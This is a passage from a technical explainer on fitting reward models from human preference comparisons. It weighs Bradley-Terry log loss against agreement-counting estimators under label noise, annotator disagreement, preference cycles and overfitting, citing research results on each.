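The sigmoid loss was ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped. The added noise therefore doesn't explain all of its advantage, though the original labels contain mistakes too. A mixture of the log and sigmoid losses, from an earlier method called ROPO, scored nearly as well. The significance tests used answers generated with ten random seeds, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The abstract of the journal version, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, makes the more modest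 claim that performance is competitive with or higher than that of existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Repairs that keep the likelihood

Someone who wants choice probabilities can keep the Bradley-Terry model and extend it to allow for wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares three ways to do this, all of which take a flip rate e as input.

The most direct way is to put the flip rate into the probability of the recorded choice:

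P(recorded choice) = (1 − e) / (1 + e^(−d)) + e / (1 + e^d)

This probability never falls below e, so a single contradicted label can add at most ln(1/e) to the loss, or 2.3 at a flip rate of 10%. If the Bradley-Terry model and the flip rate are both right, this is the correct likelihood, and with enough data it recovers the true reward gaps. Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss biased because its average differs from the clean log loss, but that does not make the fitted reward biased. The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex.

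Label smoothing instead treats every label as partly its own reverse:

(1 − e) ℓ(d) + e ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + e × d

This is the same penalty that random flips add to the log loss. Smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it does not correct the flipped labels. If 10% of the labels are already wrong, applying 10% smoothing has the same average effect as an 18% flip rate.

The unbiased correction, which Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO, reverses the sign of the penalty:

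((1 − e) ℓ(d) − e ℓ(−d)) / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(d) − e × d / (1 − 2e)

On average over the flips, this corrected loss equals the log loss on correct labels, so it would solve the accuracy-and-politeness example. But on any single wrong label, it pulls harder in the wrong direction than the ordinary log loss does, as another version of *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) notes. It also has no lower limit. If each pair has only one label and the reward is very flexible, the optimizer can lower the loss forever by widening every reward gap, including those with wrong labels, so the method needs a limit on the rewards.

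*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), takes a different approach, called R3M. Each comparison gets its own outlier term δ, which the method adds to the reward gap, and a penalty of λ × |δ| keeps most of these terms at zero. The best value of δ for a given gap is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − d, 0)

Substituting this back shows that the method leaves the log loss unchanged for large positive gaps and caps the pull of every label at λ.

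At a flip rate of 10%, and with λ = 0.1 for R3M, the pulls are:

| Loss | Gap of −5 | Gap of 0 | Gap of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Flip-rate term | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.006 |
| Label smoothing | 0.893 | 0.400 | −0.093 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.132 |
| Outlier terms | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.007 |

Only the flip-rate term behaves like the smoothed count, giving little weight to labels that the fitted reward strongly contradicts. R3M limits the influence of these labels, but that influence doesn't shrink as the contradiction grows. Its loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's result applies to it when the reward is linear.

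Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate violates this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every outlier term is zero, which makes the estimator identical to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It therefore guarantees that ordinary Bradley-Terry tolerates a small number of bounded corruptions.

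In the experiments, which used lower penalties, R3M did better than the log loss in 26 of 27 settings with simulated robots. When labels for the Hopper robot were noisiest on close pairs, R3M raised the return from 36% to 65% of what an agent achieves with the true reward. It helped less when the researchers reversed the clearest comparisons. With about a quarter of all labels reversed this way, the log loss reached 8–21% of the true-reward return on the three robots, and R3M reached 16–26%.

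R3M also improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, raising its win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each figure comes from 800 test prompts, so its margin of error is about 3.4 points.

### When nobody knows the flip rate

R3M gave a nonzero outlier term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons from HH-RLHF, where agreement between annotators implies a flip rate of about 25%. The share R3M flags depends on λ, so it cannot be used to estimate the flip rate.

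The comparisons may not reveal the rate either. A 75–25 split on one pair fits a reward gap of 1.1 with no flips, but it also fits an enormous gap with 25% flips. The data can distinguish these explanations only if some pairs are so clear that nearly all disagreement on them must be error. If people agree 98% of the time on such pairs, a constant flip rate of 25% is impossible. Including some obvious comparisons is therefore an easy way to set an upper limit on a constant flip rate, although it cannot show how often people err on difficult pairs.

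Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate e is known, and in practice they choose it by cross-validation. Their error bound for robust DPO grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). Compared with having no flipped labels, keeping the same bound takes four times as much data at a flip rate of 25% and 25 times as much at 40%.

In the robust DPO paper's own experiments, on film reviews and HH-RLHF, robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing. It had no clear advantage in the SymPO experiments, where Nishimori and colleagues gave it the exact rate of the flips they had added. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, it scored 79.7%, the same as label smoothing and almost the same as ordinary DPO at 79.6%. On UltraFeedback it scored 55.2%, slightly below ordinary DPO. The rate they supplied did not include mistakes already in the data, which may have weakened the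 correction.

### A third of the labels reversed

Even a large share of wrong labels does little damage if the errors follow the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It built 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and labeled them in two ways. In the first set of labels, the answer with the higher reward was always marked as preferred. In the second, each label was drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them.

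They then trained smaller reward models with the log loss on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. With clean labels, the highest true reward they could reach grew linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

The same formula fit the results with noisy labels less closely. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% with clean labels. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 96.3% and 98.9%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy data need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

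This was a favorable test for the log loss. Bradley-Terry noise most often reverses close pairs, where choosing the worse answer reduces quality only slightly, and the log loss is the exact likelihood for such noise. The damage could be much greater if annotators reversed a third of all labels regardless of the difference in quality. The study also did not train any model to maximize the agreement count. A good fit to the growth formula shows that more data kept helping, but it does not show how much reward was lost to the noise.

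### Errors that more labels cannot average out

The discussion so far assumes that the correct label is more likely than its reverse. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, the flip rate e exceeds one half on some pairs. The factor 1 − 2e is then negative, so a symmetric loss favors the wrong order on those pairs. The log loss does too, because it follows the majority label. Collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order in both fits. The flip-rate term and the other repairs do not help, because they assume that correct labels are more common.

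Consistent errors can arise when people don't judge the way the reward model assumes. For robots and games, the usual assumption is that people prefer the trajectory segment with the higher sum of rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with judging by regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

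In the driving game, each move costs one point, a coin is worth one point and reaching the goal is worth fifty. A car that picks up a coin and then wanders for two moves scores −2. A car that drives three moves straight toward the goal without reaching it scores −3, but its decisions are better. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the second car every time, and a model fitted on the assumption that people judge by summed rewards will learn that wandering is good. This problem is different from disagreement among annotators about what they want, since people with identical values could all prefer the second car.

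The researchers tried to change how people judge instead of changing the model. In one experiment, they showed 39 people each segment's summed reward and 43 others its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. The labels from each of the first two groups fitted the model based on the quantity they saw significantly better than the control group's labels did. This is only a demonstration, because in practice the reward is still unknown and can't be shown.

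They also trained people to judge in a particular way, with ten participants in each group and fifty pairs per person. Again, the labels fitted the intended model significantly better. Training people to use regret also led to better learned rewards, but training them to use summed rewards led to comparatively poor ones, despite the better fit. Rewording the question was the easiest change to make, but had a significant effect only for some models and settings.

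When people moved to a new game, those trained to judge by summed reward still did so, but those trained to judge by regret matched the regret model no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and the regret group reported more difficulty staying focused.

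## When people disagree or contradict themselves

When annotators split 60–40 between two answers, each of them may be unsure and pick the first answer 60% of the time, or 60% of them may always prefer the first answer and 40% the second. If each person judges the pair only once, the data look the same in both cases.

Asking the same people again distinguishes unsure annotators from certain ones who disagree with each other. If an unsure annotator picks one answer 60% of the time, two of their judgments match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while people who are certain repeat their choice every time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) builds on this idea. One comparison per person isn't enough to recover the population's average utility (how much people value each answer on average). Repeated comparisons reveal each person's choice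 probabilities, which in turn show how much better that person thinks one answer is.

### Both criteria become voting rules

In the thirty comparisons of A, B and C, A beat each of the others 6 to 4 and B beat C 10 to 0. Ten people who are all certain of their preferences could produce these results if six rank the answers A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. Nobody has made a mistake, so there is no noise to model, and both criteria work as voting rules.

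Counting agreements, which voting theorists call the Kemeny rule, puts A first because six out of ten people prefer A to each alternative. Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins, as Borda's rule does, and puts B first because B has 14 wins and A has 12.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count whenever the reward function's input is missing something that affects people's choices, such as who is judging. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward function that can give any answer any value, and a small penalty on large rewards. If some pairs are more common than others, the order can change, as it did when A and B were compared a hundred times instead of ten.

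According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Borda favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that have deep support or that a majority prefers to each rival. B is broadly acceptable, since nobody ranks it last.

Which answer is better for the group depends on how strongly people feel, and the comparisons don't record that. Here are two sets of values that would produce exactly the same thirty judgments:

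| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, each of the six | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1, each of the four | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 1, average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.36** |
| Case 2, each of the six | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2, each of the four | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Case 2, average** | **0.96** | **0.46** | **0.38** |

Bradley-Terry matches the average values in case 1, and counting matches them in case 2. No method could get both right, because the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that for any deterministic method that learns from single comparisons, including counting and Bradley-Terry, there is a population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data.

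They also give a condition under which Bradley-Terry does rank answers by average utility. People's deviations from the average must be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, with some deviations close together. Counting agreements also works under this condition, because the difference between two such deviations has a median of zero, as Manski's condition requires.

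Borda's rule also rewards lying. If three of A's six supporters claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 11 wins and Bradley-Terry puts A first. Under counting, B's supporters cannot displace A by lying, because a majority ranks A first, but counting can be manipulated in other cases.

Comparisons can also conflict because people were told to judge by different standards. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested rewards trained on this data, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 4%, and one trained on both 25%. They then fitted a distribution of rewards for each answer and scored the answer by the first percentile of that distribution,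 which penalizes answers on which the two standards conflict. The best version scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time and lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness.

### A minority that cares more

Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer to the alternative by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer the alternative by 10. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so the first group picks the answer 73% of the time and the second almost never does. The answer wins 51% of comparisons, although its average utility relative to the alternative is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to argue against Bradley-Terry. But counting agreements gives the same result, because with only two answers both methods follow the majority of comparisons.

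The two criteria differ when there are many answers. Aouad and colleagues studied linear utilities with normally distributed feature differences between answers. In that setting, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utility vectors. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's probability of choosing the first answer in a pair, so decisive people get less weight. Aouad and colleagues write in their preprint that the influence of the most decisive people vanishes, but under their assumptions it levels off. If typical utility differences have a standard deviation of 1 for one person and 10 for another, the second person has about 1.9 times the influence of the first, while an equally weighted average would give the second person ten times the influence.

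The proposed alternative, the sign estimator, also works by counting agreements. With unlimited data, it provably orders answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning each pattern of deviations is as common as its opposite. Many standard economic models of varied preferences meet this condition, but two groups of unequal size do not, which is why counting can fail in the examples above.

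To test the method, they asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between answers on behalf of 200 real survey respondents. They fitted a utility vector to each simulated person, drew comparisons from these utilities, and trained one reward per criterion on the pooled data. The Bradley-Terry reward ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average utilities, while the reward trained with a smoothed count did so on about 8%. A mixture model that sorted people into two groups did better than pooled Bradley-Terry but worse than the smoothed count. The symmetry condition did not hold exactly in this test, so counting can still work with some departure from it. But the simulated people followed linear Bradley-Terry models by construction, and real annotators may not.

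### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers x to y with a probability equal to the logistic function of β times the difference in utility. A larger β makes people more decisive. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

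(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data. At β = 5, this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population like this one. With β = 5, a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four fifths value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs split evenly too. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest.

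If each person makes two or more comparisons, the lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer. Borda is such a method, and so is counting when rewards are unrestricted. The guaranteed distortion for Borda, and therefore for Bradley-Terry, is at most the square of the lower bound (6.4 at β = 5). For decisive people, the guaranteed distortion is at least about β.

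A lemma by Gölz and colleagues implies a better guarantee for counting in some cases, although they do not analyze counting separately. If an answer wins at least half its comparisons against the answer with the highest average utility, its average utility is lower by at most the factor in the formula. When some answer beats all others, counting puts it first and so achieves the best possible guarantee. This argument does not apply when majorities form a cycle.

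Bradley-Terry can do much worse when training must keep the policy close to its starting model, as is usually the case. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve answer C, which most people like best. Most people also slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B. If that minority makes B lose to C slightly less often than A does, B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never produces C, the choice is effectively between A and B, and training selects B. The distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two answers in a pair are drawn in a correlated way. Counting agreements would rank the answers C, A, B, as the majorities do, so training would favor A.

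### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

With a restricted reward function, a fit can contradict every single annotator. Suppose four answers have these scores out of 100:

| Answer | Accuracy | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 95 |
| D | 51 | 96 |

Six people care only about accuracy and rank the answers A, B, D, C. Four care only about politeness and rank them D, C, B, A. The two groups disagree about every pair except D and C, where all ten people prefer D. If each person compares all six pairs, minimizing the log loss with a linear reward gives accuracy a weight of −0.0027 and politeness a weight of −0.0065. Both weights are negative, so C gets a higher reward than D, and an answer that scored 90 on both features would get a lower reward than one that scored 40 on both.

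B is 35 points less polite than C and barely more accurate, yet it wins 6 to 4, so the fit gives politeness a negative weight. A is 95 points less polite than C, so at the same rate it should win by more than 6 to 4. To lower A's reward, the fit gives accuracy a negative weight too. D and C are the only unanimous pair, but they have little effect on the fit because they differ by only a point on each feature. Counting agreements avoids the problem here because a reward based on accuracy alone agrees with 40 of the 60 comparisons, the most possible, while the Bradley-Terry reward agrees with 30.

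Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test methods for fitting rewards against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires a higher reward for A than for B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority's preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a consistent order that the reward function can represent. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that fitting linear rewards with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the log loss and the hinge loss, can violate both requirements. This can happen even if every person gives a full ranking based on a linear utility and all pairs are equally common. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, find an incorrect value in the proof but say it can be corrected.

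Ge and colleagues also showed that counting always meets the majority requirement but can fail Pareto optimality. In their example, a linear reward has seven weights, and six people's preferences amount to statements that the first weight is larger than the second, the second is larger than the third, and so on, until the seventh is larger than the first. No reward can satisfy all seven. Everyone agrees with the first statement, but only one pair of answers depends on it, so violating it loses six agreements. Each of the other statements has one dissenter and affects three pairs, so violating it loses a net 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 agreements. Counting therefore violates the first statement, even though everyone agrees with it.

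When everyone ranks all the answers, the results are:

| Method | Pareto, any rewards | Majority, any rewards | Pareto, linear rewards | Majority, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Yes | No | No | No |
| Counting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log loss on majority labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Ge and colleagues designed a linear method that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it takes the answers that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most other answers.

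A more flexible reward does not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some dataset makes the log loss violate Pareto optimality, and they have a similar result for small neural networks. But the counterexamples grow from four answers for a linear reward to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten, and they depend on carefully chosen features, so the theorem does not show how often real reward models fail. They also found that linear rewards can recover Pareto optimality in an idealized dataset where feature differences have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions, although the log loss can still contradict the majority order.

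Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Nasipuri and colleagues used real annotators' preferences to test a method that directly penalizes a linear reward for violating unanimous and majority preferences. It produced 16% fewer violations than linear Bradley-Terry.

### Cycles

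Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Suppose A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The order A, B, C agrees with 19 of the 30 comparisons, against 17 for C, A, B and 15 for B, C, A. As in Condorcet's example, the best order overrides only the narrowest majority, here C over A. If all three results were 6 to 4, the three orders would tie at 16 and the solver would return one of them arbitrarily. When several cycles overlap, the best order overrides the set of majorities with the smallest total margin.

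Bradley-Terry instead moves the rewards closer together. In the 8–2, 7–3, 6–4 cycle, A has 12 wins and B and C have 9 each, so the fit gives B and C the same reward and A a reward 0.405 higher. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time, but the observed rates are 40% and 70%. In a perfectly balanced cycle, all three rewards are equal, whether the results are 6–4 or 10–0. Equal rewards can therefore mean either that people are indifferent or that they have strong preferences that form a cycle.

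A model that doesn't assume transitivity can represent a cycle of preferences. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, give each pair its own log-odds of winning instead of deriving it from the two items' rewards. With hundreds of items, this creates far more parameters than the data can support. They therefore limit the sum of the singular values of the log-odds matrix, which favors matrices that a few underlying patterns can explain and keeps the fitting problem convex.

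They compared the model with Bradley-Terry on matches that they had kept out of training:

| Data | Players | Pairs that had met | Accuracy without transitivity | Accuracy of Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The StarCraft II result is good evidence that one number per player doesn't capture everything that affects who wins. Part of the gain may come from the random split, which can put matches between the same two players in both the training and the test data.

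Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all groups of three StarCraft II players violate transitivity. Their definition is close to strong stochastic transitivity, so a group can violate it without forming a cycle. For example, a group counts if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A beats C less often than A beats B. If the three winning probabilities were unrelated random numbers, 75% of groups would violate it. The 70% comes from the fitted model, because most of these players never met.

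Nobody can check for cycles in a preference dataset where each answer appears in only one pair. When cycles exist, a model like Lee and Chen's predicts choices but does not produce a reward to train on. One way to choose without a reward is a maximal lottery, which achieves the best possible distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. It picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that no answer beats the mixture on average. For the 8–2, 7–3, 6–4 cycle, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

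### Several votes on the same pair

When several people judge the same pair, a developer can keep each vote as a separate comparison, train on the share of votes, or keep only the majority label. For the log loss, the first two are the same if every pair has equally many votes, because the average loss over six votes for A and four for B is

0.6 × ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + e^d)

If the numbers differ, separate votes give more weight to the pairs with more votes, while vote shares weight all pairs equally.

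Majority labels change the fit by removing the dissenting votes that hold reward gaps down. Those votes caused the convex losses' failures in earlier sections. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) proved that linear classifiers trained on single labels can fail much as in Long and Servedio's result. They also proved that with majority labels, the classifier's error rate approaches the best possible as the number of votes per example grows without limit. The theorem requires that some function in the class matches every majority, that scaling up a function keeps it in the class, and that almost no examples are exactly tied.

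The earlier example of 400 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels reversed, shows roughly how many votes this takes. The majority of five votes is wrong 10% of the time, which is still too often for a fit with the log loss to get the order right. With seven votes, the majority is wrong 7% of the time, and the fit orders every pair correctly. More lopsided data would need more votes.

Cheng and Duchi also study a ranking based on vote frequencies. It scores each item by adding up, over its opponents, the share of each opponent's losses that came against that item. They prove that for three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent for this ranking, but that fitting the scores to the observed frequencies with squared error is consistent if each prompt has at least as many comparisons as items. In the thirty comparisons, A accounts for all of B's losses and 6 of C's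 16, so it scores 1.375, while B scores 1.125 and C scores 0.5. This rule puts A first, as counting does, although it uses more than the direction of each majority.

Majority labels discard the margins. Without the margins, all three orders in the 8–2, 7–3, 6–4 cycle score equally well, so counting agreements no longer identifies the weakest majority. Majority labels also don't show which preferences are unanimous, so no linear method that uses only these labels can guarantee Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues proved. If a reward matches all the majority labels, minimizing the log loss pushes its probabilities toward 0% and 100%, even for pairs that split 60–40.

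Losing the dissenting votes does little harm if they are mistakes, but if they come from a group that wants something else, majority labels erase more of that group's view from the data as the number of votes per pair grows. When 40% of people always prefer the other answer, the majority of three random votes still reflects their view 35% of the time, but with 101 votes per pair this falls to about 2%.

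## Whether the best count predicts worse on new comparisons

An exact fit agrees with at least as many training comparisons as any other reward of the same kind. But people have already judged those comparisons, so the reward should be evaluated by how often it agrees with new ones. Some of its extra agreements in training may come from matching mistakes in people's judgments that will not recur, which is called overfitting.

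To make the worry precise, let S(r) be the chance that a reward r agrees with a new comparison, and let Sₙ(r) be its agreement with n training comparisons. Let r* be the reward with the highest S, and r̂ the exact fit. Then

Sₙ(r̂) ≥ Sₙ(r*) and S(r̂) ≤ S(r*)

The average of Sₙ(r*) over possible datasets is S(r*). The training agreement of the exact fit therefore overestimates, on average, both the fit's own performance and the best possible performance.

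This does not mean that the exact fit predicts worse than a log-loss fit. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Best Subset Binary Prediction*, use the two inequalities to limit how much the exact fit can lose:

S(r*) − S(r̂) ≤ 2 × the largest difference between Sₙ(r) and S(r) for any reward r

If every reward's agreement rate on the training data is within one percentage point of its rate on new comparisons, the exact fit's rate on new comparisons is within two points of the best reward's. The risk that the exact fit predicts new comparisons poorly is greatest when there are few training comparisons and many rewards to choose from.

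### Fitting coin flips

Suppose that every label is a coin flip, so that no reward can predict new labels better than chance. Thomas Cover's counting theorem from 1965, which He and Little use to analyze their exact algorithm, shows how often a linear reward will still match the training labels perfectly. For N comparisons and D features in general position, the number of label patterns that some linear reward can match is

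2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 comparisons and 10 features, this is 2¹⁹, exactly half of the 2²⁰ possible patterns. Half the time, then, some reward agrees with all 20 coin flips, although it will be right only half the time on new ones.

The chance of a perfect fit falls quickly as comparisons are added. With 10 features, it changes as follows:

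| Comparisons | Chance that some linear reward matches every coin flip |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

Even when no reward matches every label, the best one still agrees with more than half of them. If P is the number of patterns in Cover's formula, the best agreement with coin flips averages at most

1/2 + √(ln P / 2N)

With 10 features, this limit is 66% for 1,000 comparisons, 56% for 10,000 and 52% for 100,000. The true averages are lower. A linear reward with a few features can therefore fit little of the noise in a large dataset, but one with thousands of features can fit a lot of it.

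Minimizing the log loss can also fit noise perfectly. When some linear reward matches every label, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so minimizing the loss without restriction will match all 20 coin flips.

When several rewards agree with every comparison, the two criteria differ in which one they choose. All of these rewards have the same count, so an exact solver may return any of them. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the log loss keeps increasing the weights, while their direction approaches that of the reward with the widest margin on the comparisons. A wide margin often improves predictions on new data, but it cannot do so when the labels are purely random.

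The log loss and the count also need different kinds of regularization, meaning restrictions that discourage a fit from following noise. The log loss is usually regularized with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit. This penalty doesn't regularize the count, because dividing every weight by a million removes almost the whole penalty but leaves the sign of every reward gap, and therefore the count, unchanged. To regularize the count, we can limit the number of features, or fix one weight and penalize the others.

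### How quickly the errors shrink

Statisticians often compare methods by how quickly the estimated weights approach the true ones. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). Horowitz's smoothed version is faster under additional smoothness conditions, and maximum likelihood is faster still if the model is right:

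| Method | Error in the weights | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Smoothed maximum score | n^(−2/5) or better | At most 5.7 times as much |
| Correct logistic model | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Moving the weights a small distance δ from their best values lowers the expected agreement by an amount proportional to δ², because it is flat at its peak. The move changes the predicted winner in a share of comparisons proportional to δ, and only those comparisons affect the measured difference in agreement. With n comparisons, the noise in that difference is therefore proportional to √(δ/n). The move becomes detectable once δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens when δ is about n^(−1/3).

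The same calculation shows that an error of n^(−1/3) in the weights reduces agreement with new comparisons by only about its square, n^(−2/3), so predictions can be better than the error in the weights suggests. A correct logistic model also does better on this measure, because its loss in agreement is proportional to 1/n.

Chen and Lee proved bounds on the lost agreement directly, without going through the weights. Apart from logarithms and constants, they depend on the number of comparisons as follows:

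| Assumptions | Bound on the lost agreement |
|---|---|
| Independent comparisons | n^(−1/2) |
| Some available reward also matches every majority, and near-ties are rare | n^(−2/3) |
| Some available reward also matches every majority, and no pair is close to a tie | n^(−1) |

In the middle row, "rare" means that the share of pairs within t of a 50–50 split is at most proportional to t. In the last row, every pair's split must differ from 50–50 by at least some fixed amount. Chen and Lee also proved that no method choosing from the same rewards can guarantee a faster rate in this last case when the number of selected features is fixed.

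The number of features matters too. In the first row, the full bound is proportional to

√(s × ln(max(p, n)) / n)

where p is the number of candidate features and s is the number that the reward may use. Using twice as many features has the same effect as halving the data. Adding candidates costs much less, because p appears only inside the logarithm.

A constant flip rate f satisfies the condition in the last row, because every winning probability is either f or 1 − f. The bound on the share of wrongly ordered pairs is then proportional to 1/(n(1 − 2f)²), so label noise raises the data needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)², as in the bound for robust DPO.

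### Less noise or less bias

A correct link function helps because it lets the log loss use indirect evidence. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, and A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 80%, and B beats C 73%. Annotators compare A with B once and each of them with C a hundred times.

Counting puts C last and orders A and B by their single direct comparison, so it gets their order wrong about 40% of the time. The log loss ranks A and B by their total wins, because both have been compared with the same opponents the same number of times. A usually beats C more often than B does, so the log loss puts B first only about 11% of the time.

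If A instead beats C only 60% of the time and the other two probabilities stay the same, A still beats both rivals more often than not, but B usually has more wins. The log loss now ranks B first in about 97% of datasets, and more data in the same proportions makes this mistake more likely. Counting is still wrong about 40% of the time with one direct comparison, but it would be wrong about 5% of the time with 65 times as much data in total.

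The log loss therefore reduces random error if its link function is right, but a wrong one can add a bias that more data does not remove, as in the accuracy-and-politeness example in the section on wrong labels.

A wrong link is harmless if the fitted gaps still have the right signs. Experiments differ on how often it causes a serious bias, depending on how the researchers generated the choices.

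### Choosing a few features by counting

Chen and Lee tested exact and nearly exact counts on simulated yes-or-no choices. The statistical problem is the same as for comparisons, except that their prediction rule includes a constant. They compared counting with two likelihood methods, logistic and probit regression, which use S-shaped curves based on the logistic and normal distributions, respectively.

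Two features determined each choice. The counting method always used one of them, with its sign already correct. It could add up to three more from a set of candidates, only one of which was relevant. The researchers chose how many to add by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the method to part of the training data and testing it on the rest. They regularized the likelihood methods with the lasso, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and tested every fit on 5,000 new choices.

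In the first set of simulations, the random errors were normal with constant spread, so probit was correct and the logistic curve was close to correct. In the second, the spread of the errors varied greatly with the features, which made both likelihoods wrong. Each row below averages 100 simulated datasets:

| Noise | Training choices | Candidate features | Counting, training | Counting, new choices | Logistic lasso, training | Logistic lasso, new choices |
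|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 10 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Constant | 100 | 200 | 95.7% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| Varying | 50 | 10 | 86.0% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 67.3% |
| Varying | 50 | 60 | 88.0% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 60.8% |

With constant noise and 10 candidates, counting agreements fitted the training data better than modeling noise did, but the two methods predicted new choices about equally well. The true rule scored about 92% on new choices, and both methods scored less than two points below that.

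The second row shows that the log loss can overfit more than counting. With twice as many candidate features as training choices, the logistic lasso matched 98.1% of the training data but only 87.6% of new choices. It kept an average of 21 irrelevant features, while the counting method could add at most three features in total. A stronger penalty raised the lasso's accuracy on new choices to 88.4%.

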